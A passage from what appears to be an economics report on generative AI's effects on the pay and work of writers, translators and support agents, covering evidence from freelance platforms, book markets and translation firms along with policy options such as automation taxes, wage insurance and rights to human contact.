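The Financial Times also heard that many experienced translators refuse post-editing and that less skilled people are taking their place. Autor and Thompson's model predicts this when a machine takes over the hardest task, but the low rates also matter, because experienced translators have better alternatives and leave first. Some companies have started to publish machine translations without any post-editing. Their cost ratio could be very high, but translators would gain nothing from it.

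Surveys of translators suggest less harm than these interviews do. In the Belgian federation's survey, more than a third of translators reported falling turnover, which suggests that most did not. But the survey was small and did not include translators who had already left the profession.

### Why average pay can rise while workers lose

Official wage figures cover only a minority of writers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' median of $76,910 is for the roughly 49,000 writers, out of 140,300, who have an employer. Its median of $60,170 for interpreters and translators covers about 53,000 of 73,900 jobs. A freelance copywriter who loses half her orders doesn't affect the median, and she remains in the job count if she still works a few hours a week.

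Average pay among employees can also mislead, because it depends on who keeps their job. Suppose a company employs ten translators, five earning $50,000 and five earning $70,000, for an average of $60,000. It dismisses three of the lower-paid ones and cuts everyone else's pay by 2 percent. The remaining seven earn an average of $63,000, 5 percent more than before, even though each took a pay cut. The company's spending on translators has fallen by more than a quarter, from $600,000 to $441,000. If it then rehires the three as freelancers at half their old pay, a survey of employees' wages won't count them, and the average will stay at $63,000.

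This is especially likely with generative AI, which seems to take over cheap, routine texts first. The loss would show up in the wage bill, but official statistics don't include a wage bill for freelancers.

The same problem affects broader studies that find no harm. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) scored occupations by how well Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot could do their tasks, then looked at official employment and wage data. As a group, the high-scoring occupations, which include writing, editing and customer service, had more jobs and higher wages in 2024 than in 2019. Broady and colleagues conclude that exposure to AI doesn't translate directly into job losses, at least in the short run.

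That is a fair conclusion about the economy, but it's weak evidence about writers and translators. More than half of the period came before ChatGPT's release, and the two occupations together have about 214,000 jobs, too few to change the total for a group that also includes programmers and sales workers.

### Small effects in Denmark

Danish administrative records allow a much better test, because they follow individual workers from year to year. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked these records to workers' own reports of whether they used AI chatbots, and found hardly any effect on pay or hours. In their research review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) put the Danish effects at less than 1 percent, and compared them with falls of 20 to 50 percent in demand for writing, translation and similar work on freelance platforms. They also noted that young workers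 in exposed jobs had lost ground in the United States but not in Denmark.

Both sets of results can be right because they cover different workers. Suppose a publisher spends $900,000 a year on its staff and $100,000 on freelancers, and uses AI to cut the freelance budget in half. The freelancers lose 50 percent of their income from the publisher, its total spending on staff and freelancers falls by 5 percent, and a study of its employees' pay finds no change. Employers generally cut outside work before they cut staff, because that is quicker and cheaper.

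Some of the work that freelancers lost may have moved to employees. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that companies need less outside help when they give AI to their own less experienced staff. An office assistant who writes the newsletter with ChatGPT, for example, can take over work that used to go to a freelancer without any change in her pay or hours. In that case, AI has destroyed less paid work than it appears from the platform data.

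Timing could matter as well. The review dates from September 2025, and content writing's share of Upwork posts was almost a third lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Among young American workers, the gap between exposed and other occupations also kept growing into 2026. Employees' pay and hours change slowly, so an effect could take years to appear in Danish records. This possibility is a reason to keep checking those records, but it isn't evidence that an effect is coming.

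The Danish result is probably a good guide to employees who write as one part of a varied job. It is less reassuring for translators, because in the United States even translators who are employees have declined in number and in relative pay.

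## Whether cheaper text creates enough new work

Writers and translators have lost orders, but lower prices could bring back some of that work. If a translation costs half as much, a client might have twice as much translated, and translators would be as busy as before. The hope that AI will help these workers depends heavily on clients buying more as prices fall. Economists who call AI so-so automation doubt that the savings are large enough to matter, while those who worry about devalued skill think orders could recover even if pay does not.

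### How much more text clients would have to order

Suppose 100 texts take 100 hours to write, and AI cuts the time by 40 percent, as ChatGPT did in Noy and Zhang's experiment. The same texts would then take 60 hours. Writers would have 100 hours of work again only if clients ordered about 167 texts (100 ÷ 0.6), an increase of 67 percent. The percentage increase in orders has to be larger than the percentage time saving because each extra text also takes less time.

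Whether clients order that many depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If the price falls in step with the hours, it drops by 40 percent, which equals about 51 successive cuts of 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1, each cut raises orders by 1 percent, so orders end up about two thirds higher. That is just enough to keep total hours the same, and clients spend as much as before.

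| Price elasticity | Change in texts ordered | Change in hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −40% |
| 0.5 | +29% | −23% |
| 1 | +67% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +115% | +29% |
| 2 | +178% | +67% |

Demand must be more elastic to keep a writer busy if the price falls by less than her hours per text. Suppose her fee is only 60 percent of what the client pays and the rest goes to an agency. Cutting her hours per text by 40 percent then lowers the price by 24 percent, and the elasticity must be about 1.9 to keep her total hours unchanged. For many translators, the price has fallen by more than the hours per text. If their rate halves while their hours per text fall by 40 percent, an elasticity of about 0.74 is enough to keep their total hours unchanged, but they earn 17 percent less per hour.

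All this assumes that a person works on every extra text. If clients double their orders but publish half the texts straight from the model, writers work on no more texts than before, and their hours still fall by 40 percent. A large increase in the amount of text is therefore weak evidence of more work for writers.

### Do clients want that much more text?

Economist Alex Imas's newsletter essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the two possibilities with a calculator factory. Ten workers each make one calculator a day, then become able to make ten each. If customers want no more calculators than before, the factory needs only one worker. If a lower price makes them buy far more, it may have to hire. Coal is the usual example of the second case. As steam engines came to use coal more efficiently, total consumption soared because steam power became worth using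 for many more purposes. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

Noy and Zhang guessed in 2023 that programming might be like coal, since demand for software could expand massively if it became cheaper. They were less sure that demand for advertising or communication could expand as much. If it didn't, companies would need fewer people to do the same amount of work. They also thought demand might fall, because a written message used to prove that somebody at the company had spent time and thought on it, which customers may have valued.

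Their doubt seems well founded for large companies, which mostly buy text as a small part of something else. A carmaker entering the Polish market needs only one Polish manual, however cheap translation becomes, and it also needs dealers, spare parts and a warranty department. If translation is 1 percent of the cost of entering the market, halving its price lowers the total by half a percent, which will rarely change the decision to enter.

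The case for elastic demand is stronger where price kept people from buying text. Few small hotels could afford a website in eight languages, and hardly anyone paid to translate customer reviews. But these are also the texts clients are most likely to publish without paying anyone to check them.

### Translation companies: cheaper words, flat revenue

If demand for translation is elastic, lower prices should raise total spending, because clients buy enough extra to outweigh the price cut. The market research company Nimdzi (2026) estimates that the language industry's worldwide revenue grew by only 1.2 percent in 2025, to $72.6 billion, and expects $73.4 billion in 2026. A year earlier it had forecast growth of 5 percent a year, to $92.3 billion by 2029, according to MultiLingual's *Charting the Nimdzi 100*. It now forecasts $75.5 billion for 2029.

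Written translation probably did worse than the total. Interpreting brings in about a third of the revenue of the hundred largest companies, and Nimdzi describes it as a major source of growth. If interpreting is a third of the whole industry and grew by 4 percent, it accounts for all of the industry's 1.2 percent growth, and the rest did not grow. The 4 percent is a guess, though, and two of the four largest interpreting companies didn't grow. The weak dollar also inflated the total by raising the dollar value of revenue earned in other currencies. IBISWorld estimates that translation revenue in the United States has grown by about 2.5 percent a year and will reach $9.9 billion in 2026. That growth is slightly slower than the rise in consumer prices between 2022 and 2025.

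Flat revenue at falling prices means that clients are buying more words. If the average price fell by 30 percent, for example, the same spending would buy 43 percent more, and the elasticity of demand would be about 1. Translators' total pay can fall even when the industry's revenue doesn't, because translation companies are spending more on software, which leaves translators a smaller share of the revenue.

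Nimdzi describes an explosion of content and says that companies now translate much material they used to leave untranslated, yet it also reports that translation companies' order volumes fell further in 2025 than in 2024. Both could be true if clients now produce most of the extra translations themselves. Some clients demand price cuts of up to 75 percent, and at that discount they would have to order four times as much to keep spending the same. Translation companies had hoped that clients would keep their budgets and translate ten times as much, but some have found "a strict limit on client demand", partly because many clients have no commercial reason to add languages.

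Nimdzi also says that AI has made staff three times as productive. That can't be true of the whole industry. If it were, output would have almost tripled while orders were falling, because staffing fell by less than 5 percent in 2025. The figure presumably applies to certain companies or steps of the work, such as project management.

### Nearly three times as many books

Researchers have measured the output of books better than that of other kinds of text. Monthly ebook releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. To judge the quality of the new books, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, took a sample of 333,000 ebooks released between 2020 and 2025 and counted how many people had rated each one, adjusting for the book's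 age. This count really measures popularity, which is what matters for how much readers gain.

The average quality of new books fell, but in each category and month, the 100 best were about as good as before and the next 1,000 were better. The number of good books can rise even when the average falls, because so many more are released. If 3 in 100 releases used to find an audience and now 2 in 100 do, tripling the releases still doubles the number that find one. Authors who had published before language models arrived released books faster, while those who started afterward wrote mostly poor ones.

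Reimers and Waldfogel first estimated that readers' gain from the book market could eventually rise by a quarter to a half. In a revised version of the study, they put the gain from books containing AI text at 7 percent in 2025, when such books made up more than half of new releases. The revised figure is safer because it describes a past year and uses software that detects AI text. A 7 percent gain is a real benefit to readers, though small for an enormous increase in the number of books.

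Authors seem to have gained much less. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, matched the full text of 14,419 self-published novels to their daily sales on Amazon. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of these books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while their revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per book fell by more than half. That comparison exaggerates the decline because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. By 2026 many of them were old, and old novels usually sell less than new ones.

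A better comparison counts only sales in the first 90 days after release. By this measure, books from 2025 earned less on average than books from 2023 in six of eight genres. Among books with no detectable AI text, the average fell in seven of the eight, so poor AI books aren't the only cause of the decline. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI came into use late and average revenue for books without AI text rose 35 percent. Average revenue for books without AI text fell most in genres with many titles on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, which pays authors from a shared pool.

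Chakrabarty and colleagues can't prove that AI caused the decline, and their sales data came from a large publisher with an interest in the question. But the pattern is what one would expect when readers have limited time. Cheaper writing can give them a better choice of books without increasing their spending much, in which case about the same money has to support more authors.

### When buyers gain and translators don't

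Cheaper text can also create work outside the occupation that used to produce it. In 2014 eBay replaced Microsoft's Bing Translator with its own machine translation system, starting with the titles of items that Americans were selling to Latin America. The share of Spanish titles that experts found acceptable rose from 82 to 90 percent, according to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu found in *Does machine translation affect international trade?* that exports on the affected routes rose by 10.9 percent, which Brynjolfsson compared to making the world 26 percent smaller.

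eBay's improved translation software increased sales more than one would expect from a modest upgrade under the so-so view. It displaced almost no one, since it replaced another program and few sellers would have paid a person to translate the title of a $20 jacket. The extra sales meant more work for sellers, warehouses and delivery companies, but not for translators. Brynjolfsson warned against generalizing from the case because eBay had to change almost nothing else to benefit, whereas most companies have to reorganize their work first.

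### Text that competes with other text

Some text is valuable mainly because it is better than somebody else's. In a hypothetical example, two hotels in the same town each spend $1,000 a month on ten articles meant to attract travelers from search engines, and AI lowers the price of an article from $100 to $60. If both hotels still order ten, each saves $400 and they divide the travelers as before. But each may worry that the other will order more. If both keep spending $1,000, they get almost 17 articles each, neither attracts more guests, and travelers have 33 articles to sort through instead of 20.

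The elasticity in the second case is exactly 1, so the writers keep all their hours. But nobody gains unless travelers learn something useful from the extra articles. For text like this, ordering enough extra work to protect writers' jobs also uses up the saving.

Cover letters are the best-studied example. A good letter used to help employers identify strong candidates, because it took effort that strong candidates found easier and more worthwhile than weak ones did. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for programming jobs on Freelancer.com, a large freelance platform. Before language models became common, tailoring a letter one standard deviation more closely to the job improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering her bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Afterward, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted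 whether the worker would complete the job.

Galdin and Silbert then modeled the market as it was before language models and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent. Workers as a group ended up 4 percent worse off and employers less than 1 percent better off. The total gain from hiring fell by 1 percent, even counting the time workers saved by not writing letters.

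Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023 to write tailored cover letters. After the launch, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52 percent, and employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores. Workers with the tool seemed to get about 5 percent more replies, though that estimate is fragile. They found no change in total hiring or wages over the five months after the launch. The average job attracted about 51 bids, and an employer usually needs only one person, however good the letters are.

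Applicants may also use the time they save to send more applications. Cui and colleagues cite LinkedIn's report that applications on its site rose by 45 percent in a year, an increase that many people attribute to AI. Each application takes an employer some time to read or filter.

AI can make pitches more or less informative, depending on who writes them. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then compared employers' and investors' judgments with what the writers knew. ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 percent overall, because it helped weak candidates slightly more than strong ones. But it reduced errors for writers from countries where English isn't the main language. In that group it helped experts more, presumably because they had struggled to show their knowledge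 in English.

### New tasks and what they pay

New kinds of work could make up for lost orders even if clients don't want much more text. Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect depends on such work, which has been important in the past. About 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs that did not exist before 1970, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which summarizes research by David Autor and three co-authors. These workers earned more than similar people in older jobs because few others had the necessary skills. This pay advantage was four times as large in work that came from new technology, and it shrank as more people learned the skills. New tasks therefore help most when they require scarce skills, and higher pay is a good sign that they do.

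Post-editing has mostly not created enough new work. Nimdzi found that 81 percent of the language companies it surveyed offered it, more than offered any service except translation, but demand fell in 2025 after growing strongly in 2024. Prices for basic post-editing are also falling, and many experienced translators are leaving because they find the work tedious. Yet 28 percent of companies report a shortage of linguists. A shortage would normally raise pay, so these companies may mean that they can't find good linguists at the rates their clients will accept.

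Nimdzi reports that translators who audit AI output, adapt it to a culture or manage the whole process can charge more than before, especially in law, medicine and finance, where companies need someone to answer for mistakes. It gives no figures for what they earn or how many there are. Some companies have begun charging by the hour instead of by the word for this work. If they pay translators the same way, careful checking would no longer lower a translator's hourly earnings.

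A third kind of work is producing data for AI. Companies pay people to write examples, label text and audio, and judge models' answers in many languages. Nimdzi says this business is growing faster than the language industry, and that clients increasingly want experts, sometimes with doctorates, rather than cheap data collection. That would favor translators who also know a field such as medicine over those who know only languages. The business still looks small beside translation. The five companies in Nimdzi's top hundred whose main business includes AI data together earned about $1 billion in 2025, some of it from ordinary translation. The figure leaves out specialists outside the ranking, such as Scale AI, and the data divisions of bigger translation companies, so the true total is higher.

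Clients also want help writing prompts and setting up AI systems, but only 16 percent of the companies offer prompt writing. Prompt writing seems the most likely of these skills to become common, since the software keeps getting easier to instruct.

In publishing, the new work resembles running a small book factory. Chakrabarty and colleagues identified 385 author names that released more books with substantial AI text after their first, and 287 of them published more per month than before. The most successful name brought in $1.7 million from eight books, before Amazon's commission. By contrast, a romance author who reportedly published more than 200 novels in a year under 21 names sold about 50,000 copies, roughly 250 per book. Knowing what romance readers want is a skill, but the earnings seem to go to a few people, as they long have in fiction.

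About half of the translation companies Nimdzi surveyed are preparing for lower revenue in 2026 from clients who have adopted AI, while about a third expect higher revenue from clients who want AI-related services. Nimdzi advises these companies and is generally optimistic about their prospects, so it has little reason to exaggerate the losses.

Some new checking work also adds less value than its pay suggests. In experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators who knew that candidates could use ChatGPT wanted 6 to 9 percent more of the costlier kinds of evidence, such as background checks. Investigators would get more work, but employers would be paying for information that cover letters used to provide for free.

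## Policies each view would justify

A government that wants to help writers, translators and support agents could tax AI software, subsidize it or compensate people who lose out from it. The right choice depends heavily on which view of AI is correct. If AI saves little, discouraging some of its use does little harm. If it mainly makes workers better at their jobs, discouraging it hurts them. If it saves a great deal but devalues their skill, it probably makes more sense to adopt it and compensate the people who lose out.

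### Taxing labor more than software

Economists who see AI as so-so automation usually start with the tax code. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that the US taxes labor at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The effective rate on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. About half of that fall came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let companies deduct the price of equipment from their taxable profits sooner.

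Suppose, with invented figures, that software costing $95 can replace work for which a company pays $100, of which $28 goes to taxes. The company saves $5 by switching. But the worker was willing to do the job for the $72 she kept, so if she finds no other job, the country has spent $95 to replace work she was willing to do for $72. If she quickly finds another job that pays as much, the country gains the $5. The case for changing the taxes is therefore strongest where displaced workers stay out of work.

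In the three economists' model, the best tax rates are 18.22 percent on labor and 26.65 percent on capital. Switching to these rates from the tax system of the 2010s would raise employment by 4.02 percent and labor's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38 percent more consumption, because people would give up free time to do the extra work.

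ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, criticized a related proposal from MIT, arguing that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the argument for taxing automation ignores what workers produce elsewhere after a machine takes over their work. Both objections are stronger in the long run. In the simple model where capital is free to grow, any automation that saves money eventually raises average wages, so a tax that prevents it lowers them.

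The tax gap probably matters less for text than for factories. A company that buys a robot gets the fast write-off itself. A company that rents a language model deducts the subscription from its profits just as it deducts wages, so its own tax advantage is mainly avoiding payroll tax. Equal tax rates would therefore do more for support agents than for freelancers, whose clients don't pay that tax. The write-offs go to data center owners, who may pass on part of the benefit through lower prices. That advantage seems likely to last, because Congress made full immediate write-offs for most equipment permanent in 2025.

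### How an automation tax works

An automation tax is narrower than a tax on all capital because it applies only to machines doing tasks at which people still have an advantage. A general tax on software would also raise the price of spell checkers and translation memories, which nobody wants translators to give up.

In a model by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, the best automation tax is 10.15 percent if other taxes stay as they were in the 2010s. Companies then automate a task only if the machine cuts its cost by more than that. Employment rises by 1.14 percent and the labor share by 1.93 percentage points. The tax reduces output only slightly because the savings it prevents are small. For example, a company that keeps a support agent instead of buying a chatbot that is 5 percent cheaper gives up that 5 percent saving, while the agent keeps all of her pay. Combining a 12.9 percent automation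 tax with a slightly lower general tax on capital gives a better result in the model.

A saving of 10.15 percent means a cost ratio of about 1.1, and nearly every ratio measured for writing and translation is higher. Even GPT-5 on long assignments with full expert review had a ratio of 1.18. This tax would therefore stop very few companies from replacing writers or translators. It would not deter any automation with a ratio between 1.1 and the short-run threshold of 5.3.

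There is also very little software spending to tax. Stevens found that businesses which had relied heavily on freelancers spent about three cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending, so a 10 percent tax would add 0.3 cents. The larger cost is the time people spend checking the output, which the government already taxes as labor.

### How high, and for how long

By default, economists strongly oppose taxing machines. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government with enough other taxes does better to leave what companies use in production untaxed, let them produce as much as they can, and then redistribute the income. Anyone who wants an automation tax has to explain why redistribution alone won't work.

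In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) argue that a robot tax can let the government give more help to workers in routine jobs. The government can see what people earn but not what they could earn. If it tops up incomes of $40,000 to help routine workers, someone who could earn $100,000 full time could work two days a week, earn $40,000 and collect the top-up too. This limits how generous the government can be. A robot tax raises the pay of routine workers relative to skilled ones, so a skilled worker has to work more hours to earn the same income as a routine worker. Working less to collect the top-up becomes less attractive, and the government can offer routine workers more.

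In the model by Rebelo and colleagues, the best tax is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next, 0.6 percent in the one after that, and then zero. It ends because people in the model choose an occupation once, before they start work. Helping older routine workers, who can no longer switch, doesn't distort anyone's choice, but lasting protection would encourage young people to enter jobs that machines are taking over. Rebelo and colleagues acknowledge that every later government would be tempted to keep the tax.

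By this reasoning, a 55-year-old translator has a good claim to protection, while a 20-year-old language student has almost none. The model also assumes that machines replace lower-paid workers, which is less true of AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) makes the corresponding argument for cognitive work, concluding that taxing AI becomes optimal when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. Support agents are probably closer to that point than employed writers, because a warehouse job may pay an agent about as much as her present one.

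Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, make fewer assumptions about production and calculate the tax from measured changes in wages across the income distribution. Their estimate is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). The best rate may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then widens inequality less. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off." These estimates are based on evidence from industrial robots. Repeating the calculation for language models would require estimates of how they change wages at each income level, and so far base pay in exposed occupations has hardly diverged from pay elsewhere.

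*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) argues for a bigger intervention, even without a preference for more equality. A displaced translator might earn $20,000 this year while she retrains and expect to earn $50,000 in three years. She would borrow against the later income, but no bank will lend to her on that basis, so she has to cut her spending sharply now. The company that replaced her has invested for gains that build up over years as displaced workers find other jobs. Its shareholders can wait for those gains, but she needs money now, and the company has no reason to take that into account.

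In one economic model, the government should slow automation while workers are moving between occupations and then stop intervening. This raises welfare by about 4 percent, or about 6 percent if the government also values equality. Giving each displaced worker $10,000 achieves less, because that isn't enough to support most of them through the whole transition.

The 4 percent is about ten times the welfare gain from the tax reform that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo propose. The models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the size of the gain clearly depends a lot on how slowly people change jobs and how little they can borrow. Freelance translators may be slow to change jobs and able to borrow little. They lost many of their orders within two years of ChatGPT's release, so a tax that takes effect in 2028 would come after much of the damage.

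Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) give a different reason for a tax in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Laid-off workers buy less, but the company that dismissed them bears only a small part of the lost sales. With ten equal companies, each keeps the whole saving from replacing a worker but bears only a tenth of the lost sales. In their illustration, a machine costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay. Each replacement then saves 70 percent of a wage and reduces the industry's sales by 35 percent of a wage (0.5 × 0.7). With many competitors, companies in this example automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profits. A tax equal to the lost sales fully corrects this. Capital taxes and basic income don't change the incentive to automate, and retraining only reduces the problem.

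Translators, however, spend almost nothing on translation. The lost sales matter only when they include everything else displaced translators would have bought, and clients offset part of that loss by spending their savings on translation elsewhere. The argument applies much better to layoffs in many occupations at once than to layoffs in writing, translation and customer support alone.

### Taxing tokens

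Some places already tax or discourage particular kinds of automation. Beraja and Zorzi mention South Korea, which reduced its tax credits for automation, the Swiss canton of Geneva, which taxes automated cashiers, and Nevada, which has an excise tax on autonomous vehicles. The European Union considered a robot tax but did not adopt one.

For language models, the usual proposal is a charge per token, the fragment of a word that a model processes. The investor Mark Cuban and the Michigan politician Mallory McMorrow have both proposed one. *Position* (2026) argues that tax authorities could easily audit token counts but would find it hard to audit a levy on layoffs caused by automation. That seems right, because a company can nearly always give another reason for a layoff.

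The rate is harder to set. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites an observation that prices per token have fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, a fixed charge per token that starts at 10 percent of the price would be 2,000 percent of the price a year later. A charge low enough for next year's prices would be trivial today. AI companies could also change what counts as a token. The tax would fall equally on a translator who asks a model for three versions of a slogan and on a client who uses the model instead of hiring her, so it would discourage augmentation along with automation.

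### A right to reach a person

Much of the harm from badly automated support falls on customers, and a rule that gives them access to a person addresses that harm more directly than a tax does. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 customers a week, the AI closed 300 cases it hadn't solved, and 60 of those customers gave up. If all 300 could have asked for a person during the first conversation, the company would have paid $360 more a week to serve the 60 who gave up. Customers would have saved nine hours, worth $180, and avoided $1,500 in losses.

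The rule also has a cost, because some customers will insist on a person when the AI would have helped them. In this example, each of them costs the company $6 and loses 13 minutes, a combined cost of about $10. If more than about 130 of the 400 customers the AI could help insisted on a person, the rule would cost more than it gained.

A 2023 European Union directive gives consumers the right to ask for a person when they deal with a chatbot or an automated adviser while arranging a financial contract at a distance. The rules have applied since June 19, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). They cover the period before signing, the life of the contract and its renewal, according to CMS Law-Now's *EU publishes directive on distance financial services contracts in Official Journal* (2023). Ireland has put them into its own law, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New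 rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026).

Other industries have no such EU-wide rule. Inside Privacy's *Transparency and Disclosure Obligations for AI Chatbots in Consumer Interactions* described the lack of a general right to human contact as a gap that the Digital Fairness Act might close. The European Commission proposed the act on November 11, 2026. It contains nearly twenty new obligations on matters such as manipulative website design, influencer marketing and personalized advertising, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it. Any chatbot rules in the final text would apply only from a year after the act enters into force.

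In the United States, Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act on July 29, 2025. The bill would require agents to disclose immediately where they are and whether they are AI, and to transfer customers to an American call center on request (Mitchell, 2025, *US Senators Propose Bill to Mandate the Right to Human Customer Service*). The Labor Department would also publish a list of employers that move call center work abroad, and those employers would lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans (GovInfo, 2025, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*). As of June 2026, the bill was still in committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

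The bill protects American agents from both overseas workers and chatbots, which are different aims. A customer with a late parcel needs somebody who can fix the problem, wherever that person is. Slator's *US Senators Propose Bill Potentially Impacting Remote Interpreting* points out that the bill could also affect companies that provide interpreters by phone or video, because its definition of a call center includes employees who work from home.

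For translation, the comparable rule is human review. A 2024 US federal regulation on discrimination in health care requires providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex or technical. The European Union's directive on criminal proceedings gives suspects a right to translations of essential documents and sets a standard for their quality, but it doesn't specify whether a person has to do the translating.

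The case for requiring review doesn't depend on saving jobs. A patient who can't read English can't check her dosage instructions against the English original, so market pressure won't catch the mistakes. But full post-editing has a cost ratio of only about 2.2, so machine translation is likely to remain so-so automation by the short-run test wherever the law requires careful review. The requirement also doesn't guarantee what reviewers are paid.

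### Faster adoption, more training

Someone who thinks AI mainly makes workers better at their jobs will worry about slow adoption. Agents at the American software company had to wait for a training session that only two people could teach, and Alibaba's agents used their assistant's suggestions in only a minority of chats. On this view, both cases support spending public money on training, especially for freelancers, who have no employer to pay for it.

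Acemoglu and colleagues propose the same marginal tax rate for spending on training as for spending on equipment or software. This is one of the few policies both sides could support, because it removes a reason to buy so-so machines and makes it cheaper to teach workers to use good ones.

This view also justifies leaving prices alone. If a government set a minimum rate for post-editing that raised the price of translation by 25 percent, and the price elasticity of demand were 1, clients would order 20 percent fewer words and spend the same amount. Translators would earn more in total only if demand were less elastic than 1. Optimists expect cheaper text to bring in many new orders, so in their view a minimum rate would reduce translators' total income. The language industry's flat revenue suggests an elasticity near 1, in which case a minimum rate would raise pay per word but leave translators'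 total income about the same.

Subsidizing adoption is risky because employers choose how to use the tool. A call center that uses public money to equip its beginners may then hire fewer of them.

### Wage insurance and retraining

If AI saves a lot, the people who gain can afford to compensate those whose skills it devalues. In the earlier translation example, automating 0.1 percent of all tasks at a cost ratio of 20 gave the average worker about $65 a year. If one worker in a thousand lost their job as a result, paying each displaced worker $10,000 a year would cost an average of $10 per worker across the workforce. With a cost ratio of 1.4, the average worker would lose about $65 a year in the short run, leaving no gain to share.

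Wage insurance is the most direct form of compensation. Suppose a translator loses a job that paid $60,000 and finds one that pays $40,000. A program that covers half the gap pays her $10,000 a year, bringing her income to $50,000. Unlike unemployment benefits, the payments start when she finds work, so they reward her for taking a job soon instead of holding out for one at her old pay.

The United States had a small program like this for older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. It paid no more than $10,000, according to Beraja and Zorzi, so this translator would have reached that limit in a year. It stopped admitting new groups of workers in 2022. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers just above the program's minimum age of 50 with those just below it. The eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following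 years, and the program roughly paid for itself. This is good evidence on wage insurance for older employees who lose a steady job.

The evidence on wage insurance applies much less to the workers in this report. The clearest losses so far have fallen on freelancers and young people looking for a first job. A freelance writer whose orders have halved hasn't lost a job, and an insurer can't easily tell whether her income fell because clients left or because she chose to work less. Insurance also does nothing for a 23-year-old whom a call center never hired, since she has no earlier wage to insure.

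Retraining would suit the young better, but its record is uneven. Beraja and Zorzi cite research that finds "mixed results" from active labor market programs, which include retraining and job search help, and other work that finds unintended effects. Choosing what to teach is the harder problem, since AI has also reduced demand for programming, which once looked like an obvious choice.

### Paying the people who taught the machine

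Paying for training data would compensate people like the software company's best agents, whose chats trained its assistant. In a hypothetical call center that spends $2 million a year on agents, suppose an assistant trained on their chats saves 12 percent, or $240,000. If the company shared a tenth of that among its ten best agents, each would get $2,400. That wouldn't make up for a lost career, but it would give them a reason to keep writing good answers.

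Authors have had some success in the courts. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so the settlement doesn't establish a general right to payment for training. Any such right would favor people with a large body of published work over those just starting out.

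Collective bargaining can also cover future work. The contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which ran until May 2026, allowed writers to use AI with the studio's consent but barred studios from requiring it. Studios also had to tell a writer if material they gave her was AI-generated, and they couldn't treat an AI draft as existing material to lower her pay or credit. Translators who do post-editing have no such protection. Many would struggle to bargain for it, because American antitrust law generally treats freelancers who set rates together as competitors fixing prices. In 2022, the European Commission eased its own antitrust rules for self-employed people who work alone.

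A broader tax on capital could pay for compensation in occupations where workers have no union or lawsuit to secure it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys proposals to tax capital income, wealth, AI chips and the energy that AI uses. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a tax on capital income doesn't change how many tasks companies automate. They consider this a drawback, but it is an advantage for someone who wants to spread the gains more widely without slowing adoption.

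### Nine directions and an objection

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson offer the fullest list, with nine policy directions for encouraging AI that makes human skill more valuable. Their proposals to use public spending in health care and education and to build AI expertise in government mostly concern doctors and teachers. But public insurance programs paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, so they could also influence which translation tools hospitals buy.

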